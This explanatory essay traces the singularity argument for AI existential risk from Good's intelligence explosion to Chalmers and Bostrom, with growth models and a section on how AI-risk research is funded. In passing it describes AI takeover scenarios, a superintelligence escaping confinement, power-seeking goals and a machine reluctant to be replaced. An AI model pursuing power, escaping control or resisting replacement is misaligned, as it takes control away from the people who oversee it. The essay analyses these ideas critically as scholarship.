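# Singularity arguments for existential risk from AI, and who funds the research

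## What the singularity argument claims

The technological singularity is a hypothetical point at which accelerating machine intelligence breaks the continuity of human history. The mathematician I. J. Good gave the idea its best-known form in 1965, when he suggested that a machine cleverer than any person could design an even cleverer one, setting off what he called an intelligence explosion. Some people who expect this look forward to it, while others fear that a machine far beyond human abilities might escape human control and then destroy humanity or permanently ruin its prospects. The singularity argument for existential risk is the reasoning that leads from Good's suggestion to this outcome, which philosophers call an existential catastrophe.

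For half a century, most academic AI researchers avoided such speculation. Vincent Conitzer (2026), who writes as one of them in *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?*, finds the recent change "so jarring as to defy belief", since within a few years an abstract idea became something that start-ups exist to build. *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026) distinguishes three related terms. Recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps to build better AI, which in turn helps more, is the mechanism. An intelligence explosion is the process it might set off, and the singularity is the end state. Superintelligence is a system that greatly exceeds the best humans in nearly every intellectual task.

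### The five premises

Writers divide the argument up differently. Spelled out in full, it goes like this:

1. AI reaches human-level skill at AI research. (A premise about growth.)
2. AI then improves itself at an accelerating rate, until it is far more intelligent than people. (Growth.)
3. One system, or the project that owns it, gains a decisive lead over everyone else. (Power.)
4. The goals of that system are not ours. (Motives.)
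5. The system acts on its goals, and humanity loses control for good. (Power.)

The argument needs all five premises, so modest doubts about each greatly lower the chance that all are true. Someone who gives each premise an 80% chance, assuming the earlier ones are true, should give all five together about a 33% chance. At 50% each, the chance is about 3%. These figures leave out other routes to catastrophe.

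It is hard to say what would count as AI improving itself. In October 2026 Conitzer joined a working group that tried to list conditions under which it would make sense to go ahead with recursive self-improvement, and the group soon realised that it had to define the term first. If humans still do some of the steps while AI speeds up the rest, Conitzer thinks recursive self-improvement is already happening. If AI does everything and people only supply hardware and approve its proposals, their approval may mean little because they may no longer understand what they are approving. *When AI builds itself*, published in June 2026 by Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, uses a stricter test, under which a system must design and develop its own successor fully autonomously. Anthropic wrote that by this test, "We are not there yet."

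The speed of the process depends on what the AI is improving. Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* separates three feedback loops: software, chip technology and chip production. Better software needs only a new training run, whereas more chips need new factories. So an explosion in software alone would be the quickest to start and leave the least time to react.

Faster growth can also turn a small lead into a large advantage in power. Suppose two companies are six months apart. If capability doubles every two years, the leader is about 19% ahead. If it doubles every month, the leader is ahead by a factor of 64. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord gives this widening gap as one reason to fear recursive self-improvement. He also warns that AI capabilities could advance faster than safety research and society's ability to respond.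 A single misaligned AI, meaning one with goals its developers did not intend, could deliberately corrupt every later system. Bigger jumps between releases would also remove the chance to learn from the mistakes of moderately powerful systems. Eliezer Yudkowsky founded the Singularity Institute, an early research organisation devoted to these questions. In a passage quoted in *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025), he argues that humans would be too slow to restrain a strongly self-improving AI, so the preferences of the first one could determine most of the future.

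Two ideas usually support the claim that those preferences would be bad. According to the orthogonality thesis, a system of any intelligence could have almost any goal, so an intelligent system need not be benevolent. According to the instrumental convergence thesis, agents with very different goals tend to want the same means, such as resources and power. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) adds that the argument also requires that developers cannot reliably remove the tendency to seek power before release, and that a superhuman agent acting on it could do catastrophic harm. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) argues that the usefulness of power proves little, because power helps with nearly any goal, including a selfless wish to benefit humanity. The paper holds that the argument must also show that agents are likely to pursue their goals to the point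 of permanent ruin for humans, and it finds significant obstacles in the existing arguments for that claim.

People also disagree about what the last premise means. Conitzer found that members of the working group had three different outcomes in mind. Some pictured a much more powerful version of present AI, which hacks systems and proves theorems but is mostly confined to computers. Others pictured AI that runs factories and robots but still thinks in terms people can follow. A few pictured AI whose concepts are so far beyond ours that asking for our opinion would be like asking a dog whether to move to Japan or to Turkey. Safeguards that would help against one of these outcomes seem irrelevant to another.

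### A quantity, its growth and a break in history

The two growth premises together make up the singularity hypothesis, and the rest of the argument depends on it. *Against the singularity hypothesis*, by the philosopher David Thorstad, takes its definition from a 2012 volume edited by Amnon Eden and colleagues. Under this definition, a singularity hypothesis is the claim that the growth of some quantity will accelerate and that this acceleration will lead to a discontinuity in human history. In this argument, the quantity is the general intelligence of AI systems.

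Intelligence has no agreed unit. Ord gives the example of chess programs, which have improved in roughly a straight line on the standard Elo rating scale. But an Elo rating is the logarithm of a more basic measure of playing strength, and on that measure the same programs have improved exponentially. Both descriptions are correct, so a statement like "AI progress is faster than exponential" means little unless the scale is stated.

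Thorstad finds that most advocates associate the break in history with a machine several orders of magnitude more intelligent than the average human. The philosopher David Chalmers' standard is a machine as far beyond the most intelligent human as that human is beyond a mouse. A thousandfold increase in intelligence is therefore a fair target for comparing kinds of growth.

### Four kinds of growth

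Economists often write growth as

$$\frac{dA}{dt} = kA^r$$

where $A$ is the quantity, $k$ sets the pace, and $r$ is how strongly the present level feeds back into further growth. With $r = 0$ there is no feedback and growth is linear. With $r = 1$ growth is exponential, and the quantity doubles at regular intervals. With $r$ above 1 growth is hyperbolic: every doubling comes sooner than the last, and the curve reaches infinity at a finite date. That is a singularity in the mathematical sense. Logistic growth starts out like an exponential and then flattens under a ceiling $K$, because a braking term, $kA^2/K$, becomes important as $A$ gets large.

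These four curves all start at 1 and reach 2 after two years. The hyperbola has $r = 2$, and the logistic curve has a ceiling of 1,000.

| Year | Linear | Exponential | Hyperbolic | Logistic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 3 | 2.5 | 2.8 | 4 | 2.8 |
| 3.9 | 2.95 | 3.86 | 40 | 3.85 |
| 10 | 6 | 32 | no value | 31 |
| 20 | 11 | 1,024 | no value | 506 |
| 30 | 16 | 32,768 | no value | 970 |

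A thousandfold rise takes almost 2,000 years on the linear curve and 20 years on the exponential one. But exponential growth can be slow. Thorstad points out that at 2% a year, the same rise takes almost 350 years. This is why most writers on the intelligence explosion have faster growth in mind.

The hyperbola takes two years to double the first time, one year the next, then six months, then three, and the total never exceeds four years. Starting from 1, it passes 1,000 about a day and a half before the end of year four, and a million about two minutes before the end. Ray Solomonoff, one of the founders of AI research, derived this sequence from a toy model in 1985. The model assumes that computing speed has been doubling every two years and that AI takes over the work of improving it. Once speed has doubled, the digital researchers think twice as fast, so the next doubling takes half as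 long.

Ord is not sure that anyone in the field expects a real infinity. The usual claim is that a hyperbola might fit growth better than an exponential for a while, perhaps over a huge range of capability, before growth follows some other pattern. World population is a cautionary example. Thorstad recalls a 1960 model, fitted to a long run of accelerating growth, that predicted an infinite population in 2026. In 2019 the United Nations expected population to level off at about 11 billion by 2100.

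At year 10 in the table, the exponential stands at 32 and the logistic curve at 31, so an observer at that point couldn't tell which curve they were on. Anthropic acknowledges this difficulty in *When AI builds itself*, which describes three possible futures. In one of them, its steep trends turn out to be S-curves, though Anthropic thinks this is unlikely.

Ord also has a more technical objection to the hyperbola, and it seems a good one. The equation above treats feedback as instantaneous, but AI improves in rounds, each of which takes what Ord calls the generation time. If that time can never fall below some minimum, only finitely many rounds fit in before any given date. Each adds a finite amount, so the curve cannot reach infinity. Suppose that each round adds the square of the current level, the step-by-step equivalent of $r = 2$. The sequence runs 1, 2, 6, 42, 1,806, and then over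 three million, which is very fast growth but has no singularity. An AI could rewrite the software that surrounds it in seconds, but designing better ways to train a model takes months, and replacing the most advanced chip-making technology takes decades. Ord therefore thinks it plausible that growth would speed up as AI took over the work, settle into a much faster but steady exponential, and finally flatten.

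The argument about catastrophe depends on rapid growth lasting through several orders of magnitude, a claim Thorstad thinks advocates have not supported. Whether growth ends in an asymptote matters less, since a thousandfold rise in a few years would presumably be alarming enough without one.

### Two things it is not

Ray Kurzweil, the inventor and author who did most to popularise the word "singularity", uses it to describe a hopeful future. MIT SHASS's *Ray Kurzweil ’70 reinforces his optimism in tech progress* (2025) reports on his October 2025 lecture at MIT, where he predicted that people will merge with AI by 2045 and that their intelligence will then expand a millionfold. He acknowledged that AI poses real threats, but said "we are not doomed to fail to control any of these risks."

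Yudkowsky (2007) sorted talk of the singularity into three schools and complained that people kept conflating them. Kurzweil's school predicts dates by extrapolating smooth curves of technological change. A second, which Yudkowsky traces to the novelist Vernor Vinge, holds that the future after smarter-than-human minds is unpredictable. The intelligence explosion school, which includes Yudkowsky and Good, expects a feedback loop that would break the old curves, because progress would no longer run at the speed of human thought. Kurzweil did not expect a singularity in the mathematical sense. Ord notes that he preferred an equation whose solution grows faster than any exponential but stays finite at every date, because a finite world could hardly yield infinite knowledge.

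The singularity argument is also often confused with arguments for AI catastrophe that need no intelligence explosion. Joseph Carlsmith's *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021), a report for the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, argues from six premises: (1) by 2070 it becomes possible and affordable to build AI that plans strategically and outperforms the best humans at tasks that confer power; (2) there are strong incentives to build it; (3) making it safe is much harder than making it look attractive to use; (4) some of these systems seek power in harmful ways; (5) the problem grows until humans permanently lose power; and (6) that loss is an existential catastrophe. Carlsmith puts less weight than earlier writers on recursive self-improvement or on one actor coming to dominate the world. His argument still needs a premise about the AI's motives, and relies on it more heavily.

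*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) also does not assume coordinated power-seeking. It argues that economies, states and cultures serve people tolerably well largely because they depend on human work and participation. Companies that replace people with cheaper AI would outcompete those that do not, and a state funded by taxes on AI profits would have little reason to care whether its citizens have a say. No single step would look like a takeover, yet humans would end up unable to influence anything important. Atoosa Kasirzadeh's *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2024) similarly distinguishes "decisive" risks, which strike in one event, from "accumulative" ones, which build up from smaller harms. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) points out that such accounts still assume uninterrupted progress in AI.

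Refuting the singularity hypothesis would therefore not refute these arguments. Thorstad accepts this but thinks they are weaker without the hypothesis, because if AI improves slowly, rivals and governments have time to respond, the systems may lack the power to destroy humanity, and the need to act now is less obvious.

### How the research is paid for

Belief in the argument has moved a good deal of money. Thorstad says the singularity hypothesis helped shift donors in effective altruism from global health towards preventing catastrophe. Effective altruism is a movement that uses evidence and reasoning to decide how to do the most good. Researchers receive the money in several forms, which differ greatly in how much control the funder has over the work.

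A donor to a university centre chooses its subject and then gives up most control. Southern Utah University, whose policy is fairly typical, lets donors restrict a gift to a professorship, a scholarship or research in a defined area, but the gift is irrevocable and carries no contractual requirements. A donor can therefore found a centre for AI risk but cannot take the money back if its staff decide that the risk is small.

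A project grant is closer to a purchase, because the university agrees to do a defined piece of work. According to CSU Pueblo's *Guidance on Distinguishing Gift vs Grants in External Funding*, sponsors usually keep the right to inspect spending line by line and to demand repayment of anything spent on other purposes. Sponsors can influence the question, the budget and the timetable, but it is harder for them to influence the findings, and universities watch for attempts to control publication. For example, a clause that requires researchers to delay publication triggers an automatic review under the University of Kansas' *Gift or sponsored project determinations*.

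The funder of a student fellowship typically sets the field and helps choose who gets the money, while the student and supervisor decide what the thesis says. Any influence the funder has shows up years later, in who works in the field.

Funders also support independent nonprofits, which do much of the work on AI risk. Open Philanthropy's page *Safe AI Forum Operating Expenses* lists both project grants and general support. The Forecasting Research Institute received $358,850 for a project on tests that would warn of dangerous AI capabilities, while GovAI, which studies how to govern AI, received $2.5 million to spend as it saw fit. General support gives the funder very little control on paper, but a nonprofit has no tuition fees and often no endowment, so the prospect of renewal matters a lot. Open Philanthropy, the largest philanthropic funder of AI safety, changed its name to Coefficient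 Giving in November 2025. Its *Request for Proposals* on AI governance offers grants of $200,000 to $2 million a year, typically for one or two years, for projects that help mitigate catastrophic risks from advanced AI. A researcher who doubts that there are such risks has little reason to apply, so the funder can steer research this way without a contract.

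## 1965 to 2004: the first statements and the Singularity Institute

The singularity argument had no dedicated institution for its first thirty-five years. A few mathematicians, a roboticist and a novelist worked on it alongside their jobs, and most of them were hopeful about its implications.

### Good's ultraintelligent machine

People feared that machines might take over before anyone had explained how they could. *AI Risk & Opportunity* (Muehlhauser 2012), a timeline of early ideas, quotes Alan Turing's view in 1951 that thinking machines would soon "outstrip our feeble powers" and that people should at some stage expect them to take control. I. J. Good proposed a mechanism in a 1959 lecture at IBM, saying that a good enough machine could design a better one and that an "explosion" would follow. He thought this might end in utopia or in the extermination of the human race, so the important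 thing was to give the machines the aim of serving people.

Good (1962), in *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence*, argued that the early steps toward an intelligent machine would be the hard ones. Evolution took billions of years to produce a human baby, but only about a million of those years were spent in human form, so the main problem was to build something with the latent intelligence of a small lizard. A machine with the potential of a baby would cost many times more, but one with the potential of a baby Newton would cost only a small percentage more than that. People could then educate the machine, teach it how it was made and ask it to design a larger and cheaper one. Good saw that a selfish machine might not want to replace itself with something better, and proposed letting it improve itself instead, for example by growing. He wanted there to eventually be only one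 such machine, under the control of the United Nations. If America and Russia each built one, he presumed that the two machines would hold a summit and decide to merge. He guessed that all this would happen in 1978.

*Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good, 1965) contains the version of the argument that people still quote. It defines an ultraintelligent machine as one that can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever. Designing machines is one of those activities, so an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than people can, including better ones than itself. Each new machine could do the same, and Good concluded that there would "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion, which would leave human intelligence far behind. The first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people need ever make, as long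 as it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control."

The definition establishes that the machine would design better machines than we could, but not that an explosion would follow, because "better" could mean better by any amount. If each generation gained half as much as the one before, the gains from an endless series of generations would total only twice the first gain. In 1962 Good had suggested that there might be a ceiling, because a brain above a certain size might become "mentally unbalanced", much as companies and countries can grow too large to run. He thought it "odds on" that no ceiling existed, but had no conclusive argument.

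The docility condition determines only whether people could safely leave inventing to the machine, not whether the explosion happens. It is also odd, since the machine itself is supposed to explain how to control it, and we would have to trust that explanation before we had control. Quotations often leave the condition out. Sandberg (2009), in *An overview of models of technological singularity*, ends the quoted sentence just before it.

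Good's 1965 paper opens by claiming that human survival depends on building an ultraintelligent machine early, and most of it concerns how a brain, or a machine like one, might store meaning. Control wasn't his main worry. He expected the first ultraintelligent machine to contain "vast artificial neural circuitry", and thought someone would more likely than not build it before the end of the century.

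### Solomonoff's model and its assumptions

Good gave no growth rates. The simplest way to add them is a model that Ord simplified from one by Ray Solomonoff, in which AI researchers run on the chips they improve. The first doubling of chip speed takes 2 years, the second takes 1 year, the third takes half a year, and so on. Everything after the first doubling is the same process at twice the speed, so the total waiting time $S$ satisfies $S = 2 + S/2$, which gives 4 years.

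The original, Solomonoff (1985), in *The time scale of artificial intelligence*, also includes money. Let $c$ be the size of the computer science community, human and artificial, with the human community counted as 1. Let $x$ be the computing power that a dollar buys, and $R$ the rate of spending on AI researchers. Then

$$\frac{dc}{dt} = Rx, \qquad \frac{d\ln x}{dt} = Ac$$

According to the first equation, spending adds researchers, and adds more of them as computing gets cheaper. According to the second, computing gets cheaper at a rate proportional to the number of researchers. Solomonoff set $A$ at 0.173, so that the human community alone would double $x$ every four years. Dividing one equation by the other and integrating gives

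$$\frac{dc}{dt} = \frac{A}{2}(c^2 - 1) + R$$

The $c^2$ makes the growth hyperbolic, with an exponent of 2, so $c$ reaches infinity at a finite date for any positive spending. If one year's spending at the starting price buys as much capacity as the whole human community has ($R = 1$), Solomonoff put that date 4.62 years away. At a tenth of the spending it is 11.11 years away, and at a hundredth it is 21.51 years away, less than five times as long as at $R = 1$. Solving the equation exactly gives 4.52, 11.00 and 21.38 years, so the printed figures are slightly too long.

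He estimated that a machine with the computing power of a brain would cost perhaps $10 million in 1985, so 10,000 of them, enough to match the world's computer scientists, would cost $100 billion. Forty years of falling prices would bring that down to $100 million. If $10 million were spent each year from then on, the infinity point would arrive after about 11 more years. He thought the bottleneck was a general theory of problem solving, not hardware, and that developing the theory could take anything from 1 to 50 years.

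The simplified model's result depends mainly on the assumption that each doubling of computing speed takes the same amount of research. If each doubling instead needs 1.8 times as much research as the last, each wait is only 10% shorter than the one before, and the model reaches infinite speed after 20 years instead of 4. If each doubling needs twice as much, the waits stay at two years and growth is exponential. If it needs three times as much, the waits lengthen to 3 years, then 4.5, and progress slows down. Ord points out that keeping computing on its historical trend has required more and more labour, as well as more capital. The model also assumes that factories can turn a better design into chips without delay.

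Solomonoff didn't take the infinity literally. He wrote that infinities in science usually show where equations stop being valid, and that the critical assumption here was a continued exponential fall in the cost of computing. That fall had depended on a series of radically new technologies, from vacuum tubes to large-scale integrated circuits, and he admitted that expecting more of them was partly faith. But he thought the scientific community would very likely grow a hundredfold within those 11 years. A community that size could produce a century's worth of advances in a single year, comparable to relativity, aeroplanes and the hydrogen bomb. This pace was his main worry, because people had managed nuclear energy badly even with decades to think about it. He advised against using any technology that the machines couldn't explain. He didn't discuss machines turning against their owners.

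### Moravec's weaker conditions

The roboticist Hans Moravec asked how much of this optimism a mathematical model of the singularity requires. His *Simple Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity* (1999) starts with a model in which each new piece of knowledge multiplies computing power. If humans add knowledge at a steady pace, computing power grows exponentially, as in Moore's law. If computers also add knowledge, in proportion to their power, computing power reaches infinity at a finite date. This would be hard to see coming, because with a two-year doubling time, computing power would be only 5% above the ordinary trend nearly nine years before the singularity and a little under 60% above it three years before.

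Moravec then decided that the multiplying assumption was "surely too optimistic". A faster sorting algorithm and a better chip layout multiply each other's benefits, but much new knowledge just makes older knowledge obsolete. He weakened the assumption and found that a singularity still occurred even if computing power grew only as the square of knowledge. That could happen if the power of each computer and the number of computers both grew in proportion to knowledge. If total computing power grew only in proportion to knowledge, growth was only exponential.

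The same result holds for successive generations of machines if development time is inversely proportional to the speed of the machines doing the work. Suppose the second generation is 4 times as fast as the first, the third 9 times and the tenth 100 times, compared with 512 times for the tenth under steady doubling. If the first generation takes two years, infinitely many generations still fit into about 3.3 years. If the second generation is only twice as fast as the first, the third 3 times and the tenth 10 times, the total time has no limit and there is no singularity.

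Moravec (2003), in *SIMPLER Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity*, reduced this to the growth equation $dx/dt = x^r$. If $r$ is only slightly above 1, there is still a singularity, but it may be too distant to matter much. The table shows what happens when $x$ starts growing at a rate that, if constant, would double it every two years.

| Exponent $r$ | Infinity after | Thousandfold rise after |
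|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2.9 years | 2.9 years |
| 1.5 | 5.8 years | 5.6 years |
| 1.1 | 29 years | 14 years |
| 1.01 | 289 years | 19.3 years |
| 1 | never | 19.9 years |

At an exponent of 1.01, the thousandfold rise arrives about eight months earlier than it would on an ordinary exponential. So an argument about catastrophe has to show that $r$ is well above 1.

Sandberg objects that Ray Kurzweil's model of fast but always finite growth avoids a singularity only because it assumes that computing resources grow at a fixed rate, independent of knowledge. If growing knowledge also increased those resources, as one would expect, the model would produce a singularity.

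### What Vinge added

Vinge (1993) popularized the term "singularity" in *Technological Singularity*, an essay he presented at a symposium sponsored by a NASA research centre. In 1958 the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam had recalled a conversation with John von Neumann about technology approaching "some essential singularity" in human history. Vinge thought that von Neumann had ordinary progress in mind, whereas he himself saw the creation of minds greater than human ones as essential. He said he would be surprised if that happened before 2005 or after 2030.

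Vinge described four routes to superhuman intelligence. Computers might become superhumanly intelligent, large networks might "wake up" together with their users, people might become so closely linked to computers that the combination counted as superhuman, or biological science might find ways to improve the human brain. The only alternative to machines that Good had considered was breeding human geniuses, in case machine intelligence reached a limit. Vinge thought that amplifying human intelligence would probably be easier than building AI from nothing, because the hardest problems have already been solved in humans. He had hoped it would be safer too, but wasn't convinced, because it could create "a rather sinister elite" with a competitiveness evolved over millions of years, and a mind built from scratch might turn out kinder.

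Vinge's most distinctive claim is that we cannot predict what happens after the singularity. Animals adapt at the speed of natural selection, but people can test ideas in their heads thousands of times faster. Minds that could test ideas much faster than we do would make our existing models of the world useless. He reported that science fiction writers already felt "an opaque wall across the future", because their careful extrapolations kept leading to something they couldn't describe.

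If this is right, nobody could show that the new era would be good or bad, and Vinge listed human extinction only as a possibility. His case for worry rests on events before the singularity. He argued that the economic and military advantages of automation are so large that a government which banned it would ensure that somebody else got it first. He also argued that people could not keep a superhumanly intelligent machine locked up. A person confined at home by captors who thought a million times more slowly would surely find a way out over years of the prisoner's own time. Any built-in rules strict enough to work would make the machine less capable, so competition would favour machines without them.

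The argument from competition seems the stronger of the two. The story of the prisoner assumes that the machine wants to leave, which a sceptic would question. Vinge had no detailed account of what a superhuman machine would want, but he criticised Good for missing the most disturbing consequence of the explosion, which is that such a machine would not be our tool any more than people are the tools of rabbits.

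### Extropians and transhumanists

Most early enthusiasts for these ideas were transhumanists, who want to use technology to overcome the biological limits of human life. The extropians, a group that formed around the philosopher Max More in the late 1980s, were among the most optimistic of them. In *Max More and Ray Kurzweil on the Singularity*, More credits Vinge's 1986 novel *Marooned in Realtime* with popularising the term "singularity". He counts Vinge, Moravec and the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky among his influences, along with Timothy Leary's programme of space migration, increased intelligence and longer life. The extropians hoped to achieve both superintelligence and very long lifespans, and some critics in the 2020s traced later movements concerned with AI risk back to them. Not all extropians expected runaway progress, though. Sandberg cites their own list of frequently asked questions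 for a more modest meaning of "singularity", the point at which technological growth stops speeding up and starts to slow down.

### The Singularity Institute

Eliezer Yudkowsky founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence in 2000 with funding from Brian and Sabine Atkins, whom the EA Forum lists as co-founders. It set out to bring about the singularity sooner. Early projects included Flare, a programming language meant to help create superhuman AI, and a document called "The Plan to Singularity".

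Yudkowsky then came to think that a superintelligent AI could be a danger to humanity. The institute's early work also included "Creating Friendly AI", about AI that would be good for people, so the machine's goals were a concern almost from the start. By 2005 the institute had moved to Silicon Valley and was concentrating on identifying and managing the risks. This reversal didn't require a new view about growth, because expecting an intelligence explosion becomes a reason to be careful instead of a reason to hurry once someone stops assuming that a vastly intelligent mind will be benevolent.

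According to Timelines Wiki's *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute*, Peter Thiel, the investor who co-founded PayPal, supported the Singularity Institute from 2004 to 2009, when Tyler Emerson was executive director. Live Forever Club's *Thiel Foundation*, a secondary source, reports that Thiel offered $100,000 in February 2006 to match other people's donations and put up half of a $400,000 matching fund in May 2007. It puts the Thiel Foundation's total giving at more than $1,627,000 and says that Thiel considers a singularity desirable. That view is compatible with funding research into its dangers, since anyone who wants a singularity has reason to want it to go well.

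Thiel also supported the cause in public, joining the institute's advisory board and taking part in the first Singularity Summit, held at Stanford in May 2006. The summit became an annual conference. After the 2012 summit the institute sold the conference and its own name, and in January 2013 it became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, or MIRI. Open Philanthropy later gave nearly ten times as much as Thiel, $15.9 million according to MIRI's *Top Contributors*.

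## 2005 to 2014: Chalmers and Bostrom turn the idea into a philosophical argument

While the Singularity Institute was running its summits, most AI researchers still considered the singularity science fiction. In 2008 their main scientific society, the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), convened a panel of leading researchers on the long-term future of the field and asked it to consider "the myths and potential realities of anxieties about long-term futures". The chairs, Eric Horvitz and Bart Selman, reported "overall skepticism" about an intelligence explosion, a coming singularity and any large-scale loss of control over AI (*AAAI Presidential Panel on Long-Term AI Futures*, 2009).

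The panel thought that the public, science-fiction writers and futurists focused on radical outcomes and overlooked nearer problems, such as criminals or hostile governments using AI to study individuals and then harm them. It suggested telling people outside the field how unlikely the radical outcomes were. The report doesn't explain this scepticism, though it remarks that AI scientists themselves found progress somewhat disappointing. Some panelists wanted more research to define "intelligence explosion" properly and to work out how likely one was.

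### Chalmers's argument

David Chalmers, a philosopher best known for his work on consciousness, supplied some of the missing definitions the following year. Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, uses "AI" for a system at least as intelligent as an average human and "AI+" for one more intelligent than the most intelligent human. "AI++" is superintelligence, which Chalmers measures by the gap between humans and mice. The argument goes like this:

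1. Human-level AI will arrive within centuries.
2. Once it does, AI+ will follow within decades.
3. Once AI+ exists, it will lead to AI++ within a few more decades.
4. So superintelligence is coming, within centuries or a little longer.

Each step holds only if there is no "defeater", by which Chalmers means anything that stops intelligent systems from using their ability to create other intelligent systems, such as a nuclear war or a ban. He would have been surprised to see human-level AI within thirty years, but thought it more likely than not before 2100.

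Chalmers gives two arguments for human-level AI. The first is that the brain is a machine, so people will eventually be able to simulate it closely enough to reproduce its behaviour. The second is that evolution produced human intelligence without foresight, so engineers with foresight should manage it much faster. Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom pointed out a gap in the second argument in a commentary. Intelligent beings will always find that evolution produced them, even if this took an extraordinary fluke, so our existence is little evidence of how hard it is to produce intelligence. Chalmers later relied mainly on the first argument.

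The step to AI+ assumes that people will build human-level AI by a method they can easily improve. Human reproduction is not such a method, because, as Chalmers notes, better sex does not produce more intelligent babies. Perfectly simulating a brain has the same limitation, since a more accurate copy is not a more intelligent one. Computer programs and learning algorithms can usually be improved.

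Chalmers used Good's argument for the last step and identified the assumption that Good had left unstated. He called it the proportionality thesis: an increase in intelligence always brings a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. Suppose engineers build a machine 10% more intelligent than themselves. If the thesis holds, that machine can build another that is 10% more intelligent again, and the 49th machine in the series is more than 100 times as intelligent as the engineers. But Good's definition also allows the gains to shrink. If they start at 10% and halve each time, even an endless series of machines levels off at about 21% above the engineers.

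Chalmers thought diminishing returns of this kind were perhaps the most serious obstacle within the argument. He replied that small differences in ability seem to lead to large differences in what people design: Turing gave us the computer, while an average person designs nothing of importance. This is weak evidence, because nobody knows how much more intelligent Turing was than average, and the comparison covers only one step, whereas the argument needs the same return at every step.

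He also showed that the argument doesn't need a single quantity called intelligence. Let $G$ be some narrower ability, such as programming, and let $G'(x)$ be the highest level of $G$ that a system $x$ can give to a system it creates. Suppose that we can create something $\delta$ times as good at $G$ as we are, where $\delta > 1$, and that from then on $G'$ rises at least in proportion to $G$. Then each system can create a successor at least $\delta$ times as good as itself, and the $n$th system can have at least $\delta^n$ times our ability. Any other ability, $H$, will also explode if a large enough rise in $G$ always brings some rise in $H$.

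An explosion in programming skill ($G$) endangers humanity only if skills like planning, persuasion or warfare ($H$) improve with it. Chalmers called it a substantive open question whether they would, but he suspected that enough abilities would rise together to make an explosion interesting.

Chalmers thought the most likely defeaters were motivational. People might decide not to build such systems, governments might stop them, or an AI+ might see that creating a successor was against its own interests. When he raised the idea of prevention with cadets and staff at the US military academy at West Point, they agreed that the government would not try it because, as Vinge had argued, someone else would build the systems first.

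### The replies

The *Journal of Consciousness Studies* published 26 commentaries on the paper. In *The Singularity: A Reply* (2012), Chalmers counted about four that described a singularity as likely, eleven that were sympathetic to the idea, three that were mildly sceptical and seven that rejected it outright. Only three of those seven discussed his premises in detail.

The AI researcher Drew McDermott objected that a series of ever smaller improvements can approach a limit, which is a real possibility (the 21% case above). Chalmers answered that his definitions already require each machine to beat its predecessor by a fixed minimum. That fixes the logic, but whether such machines will exist still depends on the proportionality thesis. McDermott also argued that no method of building AI can be extended without limit if, as most computer scientists believe, some problems with easily checked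 answers are inherently hard to solve. Two Singularity Institute researchers replied in *Singularity Hypotheses*, a 2012 Springer volume edited by Amnon Eden and colleagues. They wrote that an explosion needs only a machine that vastly outperforms humans, not one that solves every such problem efficiently. Their reply seems right, since human brains face the same hard problems.

Horvitz and Selman's *Interim Report from the Panel Chairs* (2012), in the same Springer volume, set out the AAAI panel's scepticism. A response printed with the report was more cheerful than either side. It argued that discussion of the singularity, unlike discussion of climate change, is only partly about avoiding disaster, so more and more people would take up the subject, mostly for happy reasons.

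Several commentators in the journal thought Chalmers had left out something essential to human intelligence. The neuroscientist Susan Greenfield suggested understanding, and others suggested having a body or living in a culture. Chalmers replied that the same argument works if any of these replaces "intelligence". Igor Aleksander, an AI researcher, thought that designing a mind better than ours would require complete knowledge of our own. Chalmers said that machine learning and artificial evolution could produce such a mind without that knowledge, and later experience has supported him, because developers now train very capable models that they only partly understand.

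The philosopher Selmer Bringsjord argued that humans belong to a class of systems that no ordinary computer can match or create. Chalmers answered that even if such classes mattered for intelligence, mice, apes and Einstein might all belong to the same one, which would leave plenty of room for intelligence greater than ours. In *Singularity and Inevitable Doom*, Prinz objected that the argument "proves both too much and too little". He reasoned that if superintelligence is so likely, it has probably happened already, and we are probably living in a simulation run by superintelligent beings, who he expected would destroy us before we became a threat. Chalmers doubted that they would be watching, because most simulations probably run unobserved, and he counted such a catastrophe as one more defeater.

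Chalmers was mildly disappointed that none of the 26 commentaries concentrated on the proportionality thesis. The best challenge to it came from a teacher in an audience at Berkeley. If we taught someone to surpass every existing teacher, this "superteacher" could produce even better teachers, since teaching teachers is part of teaching, and there would be a "teaching explosion". Nobody expects this, presumably because a teacher who is 10% better does not turn out pupils who teach 10% better, and because pupils' brains have limits. Someone who believes in the intelligence explosion has to explain why designing AI is different. The obvious answer is that a designer can change the machine's "brain", which a teacher cannot do. But that deals only with the limits of brains, and a designer who is 10% better may still not build a machine that designs 10% better.

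For those who still doubted the thesis, Chalmers argued that even if intelligence levels off a little above ours, machines could think faster and run in large numbers. A system that did the work of the Manhattan Project in one second would far exceed our abilities even if it were no cleverer than the project's physicists.

### Why a superintelligence might be dangerous

Chalmers left open whether an intelligence explosion would be good or bad, but Nick Bostrom gave reasons to expect a very bad outcome. Bostrom directed the Future of Humanity Institute, an Oxford research centre that opened in 2005 with money from the computing author James Martin. *The Superintelligent Will* (Bostrom, 2012) contains the standard statement of the two theses behind the premise about motives.

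Bostrom's orthogonality thesis says that almost any level of intelligence could in principle go with almost any final goal. He uses "intelligence" to mean skill at prediction, planning and fitting means to ends. An extremely intelligent system's only final goal could therefore be to count the grains of sand on Boracay, or to make as many paperclips as possible. He allows a few exceptions. A very simple system could not hold complicated goals, and one that badly wanted to be stupid would not stay intelligent for long.

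An obvious objection is that a truly intelligent being would understand that paperclips are not worth much. Bostrom replies with an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit, who imagined a man who cares about his future pains except any that will fall on a Tuesday. We might call this man irrational, but he could still be brilliant at getting what he wants. The reply depends mostly on how intelligence is defined. If skill at reaching goals is separate from wisdom about them, a machine could have the skill, which is what makes it powerful, without the wisdom.

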